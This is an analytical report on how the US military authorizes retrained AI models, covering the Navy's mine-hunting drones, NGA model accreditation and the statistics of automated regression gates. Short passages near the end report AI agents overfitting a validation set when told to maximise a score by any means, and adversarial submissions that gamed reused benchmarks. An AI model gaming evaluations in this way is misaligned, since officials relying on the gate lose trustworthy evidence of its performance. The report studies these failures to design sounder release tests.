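Under Arrington's plan, vendors would upload bills of materials for their test and production environments, plus one from a third party, to the department's compliance system. "AI tools on the back end will analyze the data," MeriTalk quoted Arrington as saying. Arrington said that if everything met the requirements for a digital authorization, "we won't have to wait on a human." Carroll quotes a remark from the same year calling the existing process "stupid" and "archaic."

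Industry submitted more than 400 responses, and the department published a summary in December 2025. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*, the program now relies on common security requirements, outside assessors, and AI that handles repetitive compliance work and monitors software as it runs. George Lamb, a Pentagon official responsible for network capabilities, said "we're going to be outsourcing the authority". Taken literally, that conflicts with the rule that only the government may accept risk, so Lamb may have meant outsourcing only the assessment. Outsourcing assessment also has practical limits, because assessors must be independent of the vendors and need security clearances to examine classified software.

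The second reform was the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a five-phase framework that the Department of War (2025), the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense, announced on September 24, 2025. ExecutiveGov lists its ten principles, which include automation, continuous monitoring, training, and mutual acceptance of assessments. All ten concern cybersecurity or its management, and none covers whether a model gives correct answers. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the framework was at first only a two-page outline and a graphic, and a government shutdown delayed the implementation plan.

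Progress since then has been uneven. *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026) describes an Army Cyber Command platform built to shorten security approval to a couple of hours. On October 23, 2026, the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which lets vendors submit code for checking in near real time, even before they bid for a contract. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to log in, submit its code and "get the green check mark from our pipeline" within minutes.

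Gatekeeper opened without the most advanced AI models. The Army plans to use them to strengthen existing security tools, combine reports and help decide which flaws to fix first. Letting AI issue an authorization without waiting for a person was still only an ambition. In August 2026, Carroll still counted authorization among the military's major operational obstacles. Carroll found that nearly all the claims of dramatic acceleration came from programs that had already built their pipelines and knew their authorizing officials. A company applying for the first time can still spend months finding the right official.

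### Does a parameter file need human approval?

Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) on August 31, 2026, and that it took effect on September 8. The instruction applies to everything from cloud services to software embedded in equipment. It exempts research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use, so it covers a fielded munition's software.

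The instruction requires a human to review and approve "AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functionality". Developers remain "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code they generate or modify with AI. They must treat this code as unverified and put it through the same or similar reviews and security tests as human-written code.

This applies to a file of retrained parameters only if the file is software. The instruction's glossary defines software as programs made up of instructions, rules, routines or statements that make a computer perform an operation. The definition also includes algorithms, formulas and "related material" from which someone could produce the program. A parameter file fits this second part reasonably well. It contains numbers rather than instructions, but the munition's program can't recognise anything without them, and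 together with the network's design they amount to a very large formula.

The glossary does not define "safety-critical", but a weapon function that distinguishes ambulances from military vehicles should qualify under any ordinary understanding of the term.

The main obstacle to applying the rule to retrained models is the term "AI-generated". The rule appears in a part of the instruction about AI in software development, next to provisions on prompts, intellectual property and code written by AI. There, the term most naturally means the output of a tool such as a coding assistant. A retrained model doesn't fit that meaning because no AI model writes it.

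A decent counterargument is that if the rule exists because nobody should deploy a critical change that no person wrote, it should apply to parameters even more than to code. This argument is stronger if an AI agent chose the training images, ran the training and submitted the result, because an AI would then have generated the change in a fairly ordinary sense.

The narrower reading is still the better one, but it has an odd result. A person must approve the change if a coding assistant rewrites two lines of the munition's abort function, but no one has to approve it if engineers replace a hundred million parameters and alter how the weapon recognises its targets. The rule is only a minimum, so an armed service could extend it to retrained models.

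Extending the instruction's code review to model parameters would have limited value. Under the instruction, reviewers of AI-generated code should look for logical errors and subtle bugs, which they can do by reading the code. Nobody can find such errors by reading a model's parameters, so the reviewer would have to rely on test results.

Another provision suits retrained models better. For every "AI-enabled capability", the armed services and agencies must identify the risks of its particular use, define measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them in operation. This plainly covers the munition's model. But the provision does not require a person to verify the results, so an automated test could do it. It also does not specify the benchmarks, except that they must follow other AI policy and suitable industry standards.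 A program that measured only overall accuracy might therefore satisfy the provision without detecting the model's errors on ambulances.

The instruction also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Read literally, this covers coding assistants and testing tools but might leave out the targeting model itself, although the stated aim is to make "AI-driven components" traceable. According to Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, an earlier draft went further and introduced an "AI Bill of Materials", a record of models and their training data. The final text does not use that term.

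Developmental and operational testing continue under their own rules, and testers must evaluate the data separately for each purpose. But the instruction requires operational testers to accept automated results as evidence, provided that someone has validated them and that they reflect real operations closely enough. A comparison of two versions on held-out images might qualify if the images included caged tanks.

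### Faster approval and false reassurance

Supporters of continuous authorization begin with the harm caused by delay. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that "software was the reason that a bunch of civilians had died", while fixes for known faults awaited authorization. The quotation gives too little detail to establish what caused those deaths, but it is easy to see how delay could cause harm. If soldiers discovered that the munition was mistaking ambulances for military vehicles, a working pipeline could send them a corrected version in days. Under the ordinary process, they might wait months or go on using a model they knew to be faulty.

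They also argue that the old signature guarantees less than it appears to. Arrington called an authorization "a snapshot in time" because software changes with every patch and version (DefenseScoop, 2025). Carroll describes assessments that amount to "compliance theater", in which assessors complete a checklist without understanding the risks. A scanner that examines every release will catch a known flaw more reliably than a busy official who reads a year-old document. This case is persuasive on security, provided that the monitoring works. But even supporters disagree about what a continuous authorization is. The *cATO Manifesto* from Rise8, a company that promotes the approach, concedes that there has been little consensus.

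The term "authorization to operate" can lead people to mistake a security approval for proof of performance, because it sounds like a judgement that the software is fit for its job. A green check mark gives that impression even more strongly. The 2022 memo also blurs the distinction when it calls for a secure development environment that "instills confidence in the user base that it will perform as designed". Rob Vietmeyer, the Pentagon's chief software officer, wants dashboards that show the risk of the next update, so that a user can answer the question "Am I ready to push deploy on it or not?" For a retrained targeting model, a dashboard that showed only cybersecurity would not give the user enough information to answer it. An operator who knew only that the new version had been through an authorized pipeline might well assume that somebody had tested its targeting accuracy.

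Supporters can fairly reply that the rules keep performance testing separate and that nobody has proposed replacing it with a vulnerability scan. Even so, faster authorization puts more pressure on testers. A six-week operational test could finish before a six-month approval did, but when approval takes two hours, the test delays the new version's release to troops, and commanders will ask why an approved version is still waiting.

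A program could reduce the danger by having its pipeline report security and target recognition results separately, list errors on ambulances and other protected objects by type, and block the release of any version that lacks either set of results. The criteria for continuous authorization do not require this, so the program manager would decide whether to do it.

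## How the Navy's mine-hunting drones and satellite image models are approved

The US Navy can now retrain the models on its mine-hunting drones in about six days. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, accredits the methods that developers use to build and test image models. Both programs expect frequent new versions, so they have to decide how much to check each one.

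### From sonar images to a new mine model

The Navy's program is called Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). Its drones search the seabed with cameras and side-scan sonar, which builds a picture from sound echoes on either side of the drone. A model then picks out shapes that may be mines. Sailors used to go through the footage themselves to tell explosives from fish traps. Alex Campbell works for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. In 2024 Bloomberg reported Campbell's claim that the models had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions were two days shorter and used 10 fewer sailors.

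The models need frequent retraining because a mine on sand looks different from one among rocks or debris, and because enemies change their mines. In May 2022 DIU and the Navy asked companies for tools to speed this up. DIU chose five companies, including Domino, whose blog post *Mean time to effect* (2026) reports that there were 30 proposals. Domino's platform links the other companies' tools and lets three contractor teams work on them without seeing each other's data.

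Public accounts describe the pipeline only in outline. Filled in with the way such pipelines normally work, it has seven steps:

1. Collection: the drone records sonar and camera images during a mission.
2. Labelling: people mark the mines and the harmless objects in those images.
3. Retraining: engineers train the model on the new images, usually together with older ones.
4. Comparison: software runs the old and new versions on the same held-out images.
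5. Compression: engineers shrink the new version to fit the drone's small computer.
6. Deployment: the Navy sends the new version to the drone by radio when it surfaces, instead of taking it out of the water.
7. Monitoring: software looks for signs that the model is doing worse, and engineers use the failures as new training data.

The comparison is the regression test, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office recommends automating it. Its presentation, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, describes retraining pipelines that run a test plan automatically and show many versions side by side on each test case. The pipelines can also find wrong labels by checking where a model's output differs from them. The office had learned from earlier programs that a team will almost certainly split its data badly between training and testing the first time, so it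 advises teams to keep some data back for later. This is general advice and doesn't show that AMMO works this way.

Compression is easy to overlook in a test plan. A model with 25 million parameters takes up 100 megabytes if each parameter uses four bytes, and 25 megabytes if engineers round each one to a single byte. The rounding changes the model's scores slightly, which can lower a half-buried mine's score from just above the detection threshold to just below it. A comparison made before compression therefore doesn't test the version the drone uses at sea. Testers would have to repeat the comparison on the compressed version, preferably on the drone's own hardware.

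Monitoring has a worse problem. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, an account by another of the five companies, concedes that the Navy had found it hard to monitor its models after deployment. Part of the difficulty is that missed mines are harder to discover than false alarms. A sailor can recognize a false alarm by looking at the image, or a diver may find a fish trap where the model reported a mine. But a missed mine produces no image to check, so the monitoring software can't count the error unless somebody finds the mine by other means. The software can warn that the seabed looks unlike the training images, which is useful but only indirect evidence of missed mines.

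### What the 97 percent measures

The figure most often quoted for AMMO is a 97 percent cut in update time, from six months to a few days. The Navy showed it in autumn 2023 at an exercise called Integrated Battle Problem, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Navy Commander Eli Ford, quoted by Domino, said that staff at the exercise collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. The Navy has therefore run the whole process outside a laboratory at least once.

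Cutting six months by 97 percent leaves about five and a half days, which agrees with Domino's figure of six. The starting point is less certain, because Domino now gives two reductions, one in retraining from 12 months to 6 days and one in deployment from 6 months to 6 days. If the two periods follow one another, a full update would take 12 days, but it is unclear whether they do.

Much of the old delay came from holding software updates until the drones' maintenance, so the reduction doesn't imply that anyone cut testing short. Neither Bloomberg nor Domino gives a matching figure for accuracy, such as the share of mines the new versions found, or says whether the six days include a test by anyone other than the developers.

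The Navy's data and AI strategy of July 2026 also emphasises speed. It introduced a measure called Mean Time to Effect, the time from raw data to an operational result, which the Navy wants to keep shorter than its adversaries'. A program can shorten this time by testing faster or by testing less.

### Who accepts a new mine model?

In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its part in AMMO. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), a Reuters report, linked the contract to the Strait of Hormuz, where President Trump had said the Navy was clearing Iranian mines. The report says the software could speed up that work, but does not state how many mines retrained models had found there. The claims about speed come from the company, and a Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment.

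Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that with the company's software, drones trained to recognise Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. The meaning of "no worse than the last version" here depends on how the Navy organises its models. If one model serves every sea, testers must check that retraining on Iranian mines has not made it worse at recognising Russian ones. If each sea has its own model, that loss hardly matters, because the Navy can reload the Baltic version when the drones go back. Testers would then need to compare the two versions only on Iranian mines and the seabed of the strait.

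None of the accounts by Bloomberg, Stone and Domino names the person or office that accepts a new version of a model. The most likely office is PMS 408, the Navy program office responsible for these drones, but that is a guess. Domino writes that the project meets "strict accreditation and classification requirements", but gives no standard for how well a model must find mines. It also cites Shaun Lieb, a naval commander, who praised the speed of deployment.

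Testing may still take place in secret. A navy has good reason to hide its detection rates, since an enemy could use a table of results by mine type to choose which mines to lay. The Pentagon's rules on independent test data should apply to AMMO, because they cover unarmed systems. The Navy also has some of what it needs to test rare cases. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains its ships, describes a sonar simulator that generates data for developing and validating target recognition, though it does not link this work to AMMO.

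According to public information, sailors review the images before the Navy clears a shipping lane. This review checks individual detections, so it probably catches false alarms much better than missed mines. Suppose a shipping lane contains 40 mines. The old version of the model flags 500 objects, including 38 of the mines. The retrained version flags 200 objects, including 36 of the mines. If sailors see only the flagged images, the new version seems better to them in every way. They have 300 fewer images to review, and the share of flagged objects that are mines has risen from 7.6 to 18 percent. But four mines now remain in the lane instead of two, and only a test on images with known mines would reveal this.

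### What NGA accredits

NGA has been more open about its procedure. In August 2024 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, is intelligence from images and maps. According to NGA (2024), accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". An assessor would therefore ask where the training images came from, who labelled them, how the developers kept test data separate and what they did when a version failed. Developers also have to meet criteria for a model card, a standard document that typically sets out what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails.

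Whitworth explained the purpose of accreditation at a press breakfast (Defense Writers Group, *Vice Admiral Frank “Trey” Whitworth*, transcript, 2024). He said a model that mistook a civilian for a combatant could lead to "some sort of apology on behalf of our nation". He also said NGA would expect an accredited model on any system used for geospatial intelligence, but did not say that commercial developers must take part.

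Officials have described the scheme's levels in two ways. At the breakfast, Whitworth said a model would pass through successive levels of maturity, which concerned its quality, not its autonomy. NGA (2025), the agency's guide to its own capabilities, describes four levels that depend on the mission and the degree of autonomy. It also says the pilot will "test, evaluate, validate, and certify" models, which seems to mean running them on images as well as reading about their development.

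The later version suits targeting better. An analyst can check each box that a model draws on a satellite image, but a model aboard a drone may act without anyone checking its output. NGA also intends to supply models to the armed services for autonomous systems, and it makes sense to require more evidence for those. *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that NGA's current director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that a new framework for the agency's use of AI was nearly finished. The framework may settle which version is accurate.

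NGA sets the standards. In 2024 Whitworth left open who would do the scoring, but the agency's chief AI officer oversees the pilot, and by May 2025 NGA had accredited two models. According to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, NGA's own targeting program, Maven, was using one of them, and a partner in the intelligence community had developed the other. NGA's analysts may well be the best people to judge an image model, because they know what the images show, but an agency accrediting a model that its own program uses is not the independent testing that a separate test office provides.

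In 2026 the agency opened the scheme to companies on a larger scale. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day campaign in which firms could submit computer vision models, and notes that accreditation could help them win government contracts. The campaign ran until July 21, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). Its results do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many models entered or failed. Users would have more reason to trust the accreditation if a third of applicants had been rejected than if none had.

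### Does a retrained version stay accredited?

NGA's descriptions of AGAIM leave unclear whether accreditation carries over to a retrained model. If the agency accredits a program's methods, every version the program produces by those methods could inherit the accreditation. If it accredits a particular model, the accreditation should lapse when retraining produces a different one. The scheme's name suggests that NGA accredits models, but its official definition suggests that the agency accredits methods.

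Frequent retraining favours inheritance. At one version every six days, a program would produce 15 versions during a 90-day accreditation. NGA also has a tool, GAMBLER, for creating image models in the field, and Whitworth said training one for a unit's particular needs takes "hours or days, instead of months". No agency could put each of these models through a long review. Whitworth promised to make accreditation swift and "not like an onerous authority-to-operate".

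A new version can reasonably inherit accreditation only within stated limits, as with a legal review that covers later versions. Suppose NGA accredited a program whose developers trained a tank detector on clear satellite images and tested it on 20 kinds of vehicle. A version trained on more of these images of the same vehicles would fit that description, but a version trained on drone video, or one that also looked for civilian vans carrying ammunition, would not, even if the same team had used the same software. Someone would have to notice when a new version exceeded these limits.

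People still do much of the work in the accredited process. In 2024 NGA planned a contract worth more than $700 million for data labelling, in which people mark the objects in images. Whitworth doubted that models could train themselves safely, because adversaries would try to corrupt the training data. He trusted analysts with decades of experience to spot this. Those analysts are also busy with intelligence work, and Whitworth called labelling "an additional tax on their time". A program under pressure might therefore keep running its automated tests while its labels got worse. The decline would not show in the test scores if the same overworked people had labelled the test data.

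### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven refers to two connected systems. NGA Maven consists of the models and computing that detect objects in images and video. Military staff use Palantir's Maven Smart System to see those detections and manage targets. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reports that NGA manages the whole pipeline for developing Maven's image models. By May 2025, NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024.

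US Central Command used Claude inside Maven Smart System to generate and rank targets in Iran in 2026. Detecting an object and ranking it as a target are separate tasks, done by separate models. AGAIM, as NGA has described it, covers image models, so it would not cover a language model that ranks targets. The Pentagon wants to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release, a third of the time NGA's campaign allowed for accrediting an image model.

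NGA's published claims about accuracy are vague. Its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving Maven's models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" as one of the program's achievements. The page gives no error rates and doesn't specify which humans the models were compared with, which objects were involved, or under what conditions. A model could outperform a tired analyst at finding ships in open water and still confuse ambulances with military vehicles in a city.

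The agency has been more willing to release figures about speed. Whitworth reported that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80 percent in a year. In the same speech, he called distinguishing combatants from non-combatants the most vital task in targeting, then proposed to measure the year's progress by "how quickly you're running inference", or how fast the models process images. Speed is useful to a commander, but it doesn't measure whether the models' answers are correct.

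NGA's accreditation is also hard to connect to the models used over Iran. By May 2025, nine months before the campaign, the agency had accredited one model that Maven used, but the version running in February 2026 could have been a later one from the same process. A deadly strike on an Iranian school raised further questions about AI targeting, months before the congressional hearing that Oliverio covered. The strike alone is poor evidence about the models' accuracy, because a wrong detection, old intelligence or a human decision could each have caused it.

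Via Satellite (2024) summarises a Georgetown University study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which Maven operators switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. These soldiers had used the system long enough to know how it normally behaved, and they could turn off one part of it without losing the rest. In effect, they rejected a model after it had been deployed. The Army wants units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, or one every 3.6 seconds, and it would be difficult to rely on operators to catch such problems at that speed.

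### Approving a process instead of each version

An official who approves a process gives up the chance to examine each version of the model, but skilled people can then spend their time on the test that every later version must pass. An automated test also applies the same standard at any hour, in war or peacetime. Fast updates shorten the time that drones use a model that has not been trained on an enemy's new mines.

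A simple calculation suggests that frequent retraining would not cancel these gains, at least under favourable assumptions, even though it gives the gate more chances to let a bad version through. The calculation assumes that 1 retrained version in 20 has a serious regression, the automated gate misses 1 in 20 of those, and the next version always corrects the fault.

| | Two versions a year | One version a week |
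|---|---:|---:|
| Versions produced per year | 2 | 52 |
| Bad versions produced | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Bad versions that pass the gate | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Weeks that each version stays in use | 26 | 1 |
| Expected weeks per year with a bad version | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The weekly program releases 26 times as many bad versions, but each stays in use for a twenty-sixth as long. In both cases, the force can expect to use a bad model for a little under one day a year.

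The result assumes that the next version corrects the fault. That is plausible if the regression came from an unlucky training run, but much less so if the gate missed it because the test set has no images that would reveal it. If nobody included half-buried mines on a rocky seabed, the test will keep passing versions that miss them, and the fault may last until a ship hits one. Frequent retraining does not shorten that period, because someone still has to notice the gap and add the missing images to the test.

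Approving a process is safest where errors soon come to light and the people who approved the process hear about them. In mine-hunting, errors are slow to surface because missed mines stay hidden. Targeting may be no better, because a force that has struck the wrong vehicle does not always learn what it hit. In both cases, people outside the program could regularly choose a fielded version at random and test it on images that the pipeline has never used. They would examine perhaps one version in ten, which a program that produces a new version every week could sustain, mainly to find out what the automated test had left out.

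The process also needs a named official who is responsible for it. NGA asks everyone who takes its responsible AI course to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly, but the pledge does not make anyone answerable for a particular version of a model. An official who approves the process and also signs for every version that passes it has a strong reason to ask how the test could fail. Without that signature, an inquiry into a missed mine might find that the developers had followed the approved method and the software had applied the approved threshold, but nobody had decided to accept the version that missed it.

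## An automated release test with statistical guarantees

An official who approves an automated gate once needs to know how often the gate will be wrong. A pass mark alone doesn't provide that error rate, because a model that scores 95.3 percent on one set of images might score 94.6 percent on another. If the pass mark is 95 percent, whether the gate accepts that model depends on which set is used.

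*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes an automated release test whose users choose the chance of error in advance. Continuous integration means automatically testing every change to a program as soon as a developer submits it, and ease.ml/ci does the same for retrained models. The team tried it on handwritten digits and text messages, not on military images, but the mathematics is the same.

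### Conditions with a tolerance

Two teams use ease.ml/ci. An integration team supplies the labelled test examples and writes the condition that a new version must meet. A development team submits the versions and usually learns only whether each one passed. A condition can refer to the accuracy of the new and old versions and the share of test examples on which their answers differ.

| Typical condition | Purpose |
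|---|---|
| New accuracy above 80%, ± 5 points | Keep out versions with obvious faults |
| New accuracy minus old accuracy above 2 points, ± 1 point | Accept only real improvements |
| Changed answers below 10%, ± 1 point | Keep out versions that behave very differently |

The figure after ± is the tolerance. If a version must gain 2 ± 1 points, a measured gain above 3 points is a pass and one below 1 point is a failure, but anything in between is "unknown" because the system cannot decide. The retrained model in the ambulance example raised accuracy from 94.0 to 95.5 percent, a gain of 1.5 points, so its result is "unknown".

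The integration team decides beforehand how to treat a version whose test result is unknown. The system can reject such versions to keep bad ones out of use, or accept them to avoid delaying good ones. Even for a weapon, rejection may be the worse choice if the old version, which then stays in use, cannot recognise caged tanks.

The limit on changed answers can distinguish between versions with the same accuracy. In the ambulance example, retraining could produce the net gain of 150 by correcting 164 answers and spoiling 14, which changes 1.8 percent of answers, or by correcting 600 and spoiling 450, which changes 10.5 percent. A gate with a 10 percent limit would easily pass the first version, but its result for the second would be inconclusive. If the gate's only other requirement were some gain in accuracy, with a tolerance of one point, it would release the first version even if all 14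 spoiled answers involved ambulances.

### How many labelled images the test needs

Suppose a model's true accuracy, over all the images it could meet in use, is p. Testers cannot observe p. They draw n images at random, label them, and find that the model gets a share p̂ right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the test flatters the model by ε or more:

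P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The testers want this chance to be at most δ. If e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, then taking logarithms gives −2nε² ≤ ln δ, and therefore:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of labelled images, ε is the tolerance, and δ is the accepted chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε. For a tolerance of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and an accepted chance of 1 in 1,000 (δ = 0.001), ln(1/δ) is 6.91 and 2ε² is 0.0002, so the test requires about 34,500 images.

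The formula assumes nothing about how the model works, so it suits a model whose parameters nobody can interpret. Increasing precision requires many more additional images than increasing confidence. Making δ ten times smaller adds only about 11,500 images, whereas halving ε quadruples the total to about 138,000. With the 10,000 images of the ambulance example, testers could guarantee the accuracy of either version only to within 1.9 points, which is more than the 1.5-point difference between them.

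### Why reuse costs more

Few programs could label 34,500 new images for every version, so testers will want to reuse the same images. If they test 32 versions on them and never tell the developers the results, the correction is small. The chance that at least one of the 32 tests gives a misleading result is at most the sum of the 32 separate chances, so testers can keep it within δ by allowing each test a chance of δ/32.

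The correction is much larger if the developers learn whether each version passed. They will keep the changes that passed and drop the ones that failed. Some of the changes they keep will have passed only because they happened to suit these particular images, and such changes accumulate over time even if nobody cheats.

Renggli and colleagues deal with the problem by counting. After one test there are two possible histories, pass or fail, and after two tests there are four. If developers base each version only on the results so far, they could submit at most 2³² different models over 32 updates, or about 4.3 billion. A test that is right about all of those models at once must be right about the ones they actually submit. So δ becomes δ/2³²:

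n ≥ (ln(1/δ) + 32 ln 2) / (2ε²) = (6.91 + 22.18) / 0.0002 ≈ 145,000

| Use of the test images | Chance of error per model | Labelled images |
|---|---:|---:|
| One version | δ | 34,500 |
| 32 versions, results hidden from developers | δ/32 | 51,900 |
| 32 versions, developers learn each result | δ/2³² | 145,000 |
| 32 versions, new images every time | δ/32 | 1,660,000 in total |

Reusing test images still takes less than a tenth as many labels as using new images for every version, because the division by 4.3 billion happens inside a logarithm.

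The test set can be smaller if the testers replace the images as soon as a version passes. Until then the developers have seen only failures, so there is only one possible history of results at each step, and 51,900 images are enough. This arrangement suits a program in which passes are rare, since a force that fields a new version every week would need a new test set every week.

All of these figures are for measuring one version's accuracy. To confirm that a version is no worse than the last one, testers have to estimate two accuracies, and both estimates can be wrong. This takes about 596,000 labels with the same tolerance and chance of error, if developers learn each result. At the team's assumed rate of two seconds per label, one person would need 41 eight-hour days.

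### Labelling only the changed answers

Most of those labels are unnecessary. If both versions give the same answer for an image, they are both right or both wrong, and the image doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Software can find the images on which they disagree without any labels, so people need to label only those.

The test needs even fewer images if the two versions disagree on at most 10 percent of images. The measured difference between them then varies less from one test set to another, so the sharper Bennett's inequality can replace Hoeffding's. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of error over 32 updates with results reported, the requirement falls from about 642,000 images to 67,000.

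The team estimates that a developer who submits one version a day would need 2,188 new labels, which would take about three hours at five seconds each. This estimate does not account for reuse. At the same rate, one person would need more than nine hours to produce 6,700 labels, a tenth of 67,000.

In a demonstration, the team tested eight successive versions of a model that classified the emotion in text messages. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 labelled messages, but the sharper method worked with the 5,509 available. Under each of three conditions, the system kept the seventh version in use and rejected the eighth, which matched the trend in test accuracy.

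This saving has a serious drawback for targeting. If both versions mistake the same ambulance for a military vehicle, nobody will label that image, and the test can show that the new version is no worse than the old one while both are dangerous. In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) point out that all testing by comparison has this limit, because it reveals a fault only if at least one of the compared systems gives a different answer. A targeting program would therefore have to label every ambulance image and could save labeling effort only on the other images.

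### Better use of the allowance for error

Dividing δ among billions of possible models is wasteful because developers will submit only 32 of them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and the US Food and Drug Administration, reduces the waste in two ways. When a version passes, its share of δ moves to later tests. Developers who specify their retraining procedure in advance also get an easier threshold, to the extent that the versions they submit resemble the planned ones.

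In a simulation with 15 possible updates, most of them real improvements, an average of two passed under the standard correction and between 4.5 and 5.5 passed under the new methods. An overly strict correction also does harm by keeping better models out of use.

The same paper simulates a gate with no correction. The simulated developer submitted 50 changes that all made the model worse, looking for ones that happened to do well on 100 test examples. The gate approved at least one bad change in 75 percent of runs. By the end, the gate's results showed a clear improvement, although the model had become worse on average. The developer was deliberately hostile and the test set was tiny, but 100 images is not absurdly few for a rare type of vehicle.

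The number of possible histories also falls sharply if few versions pass. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use this to get tighter guarantees. If testers agreed to retire their images after the fifth pass in 32 attempts, the number of possible models would fall from 4.3 billion to about 243,000, and 97,000 images would give the same guarantee as 145,000 would without that rule.

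*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) removes the limit on the number of updates. Its gate gives the first update about 61 percent of the allowance, the second 15 percent and the tenth 0.6 percent. The shares shrink quickly enough that their total never exceeds the allowance, however many updates follow. The gate also tests each update on newly simulated data, so developers cannot tune a model to old test cases.

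Researchers tested the method on AI agents that analyse drug studies and product experiments, with a 5 percent limit on false positive conclusions. Without the gate, the agents' error rates reached 9.8 and 18.3 percent. With it, they stayed at or below 4.5 percent. The method depends on a simulator that can produce unlimited data with known answers. For a targeting model, a simulator could generate images of ambulances, but the guarantee would not extend to real ambulances.

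### Does reuse mislead testers in practice?

Reusing held-out data can, in principle, badly overstate a model's accuracy. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) created data with random labels, so no model could truly be more than 50 percent accurate. They picked 500 of 10,000 random attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data, and combined them into a model. The model appeared to be more than 63 percent accurate on the same 10,000 held-out examples.

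Their remedy is called the reusable holdout. Developers never see the held-out data, and an algorithm compares each model's score on that data with its score on the training data. If the two scores are close, the algorithm reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, it releases the held-out score with random noise added and counts the query against a fixed limit. Developers therefore learn little about the held-out data unless their model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned patterns in the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. The number of permitted queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as overfitting is not too frequent. In the experiment with random labels, the method prevented the false result.

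Ordinary developers seem to do much less damage by reusing a test set than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but the models' ranking hardly changed, and newer models lost less than older ones. If reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more, since their developers had more past results to learn from. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a follow-up study of about a hundred machine-learning competitions, which also found little overfitting from test-set reuse.

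One reason to be careful about applying this to targeting is that most of the reassuring evidence comes from contests with one overall score, whereas a useful targeting test reports ambulances, school buses and tanks separately. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that such detail can make a reused test set unreliable much sooner. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of artificial submissions. When they could see results by category, in 95 percent of trials on average they produced a model that came first on the reused data but not on new data, compared with 49 percent when they could see only the total score. They leave open how often this happens in normal development.

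Targeting models may also have only two possible answers, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having more classes helps protect ordinary benchmarks from overfitting when their test sets are reused. Developers also often start from a model someone else has trained. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), some publicly available language models can reproduce whole test questions with their answers. If an image model was trained on public photographs, its training data could likewise include test images taken from the same source.

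AI agents now do some of the retraining, and experiments by Bertran and colleagues suggest how to supervise them. On eight datasets, agents that learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. When the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 recorded models scored more than 10 percent better on that data than on new data.

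A practical release test checks every category but gives developers only a single pass or fail. Testers can provide some of the missing diagnostic detail using a separate set of images that they never use for approval. They must still keep the independent test dataset from developers, because no formula can correct for a developer having trained on it.

### Comparing the ambulances in pairs

Suppose a regression test on the 400 ambulances gives this result.

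| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old version right | 382 | 14 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 2 |

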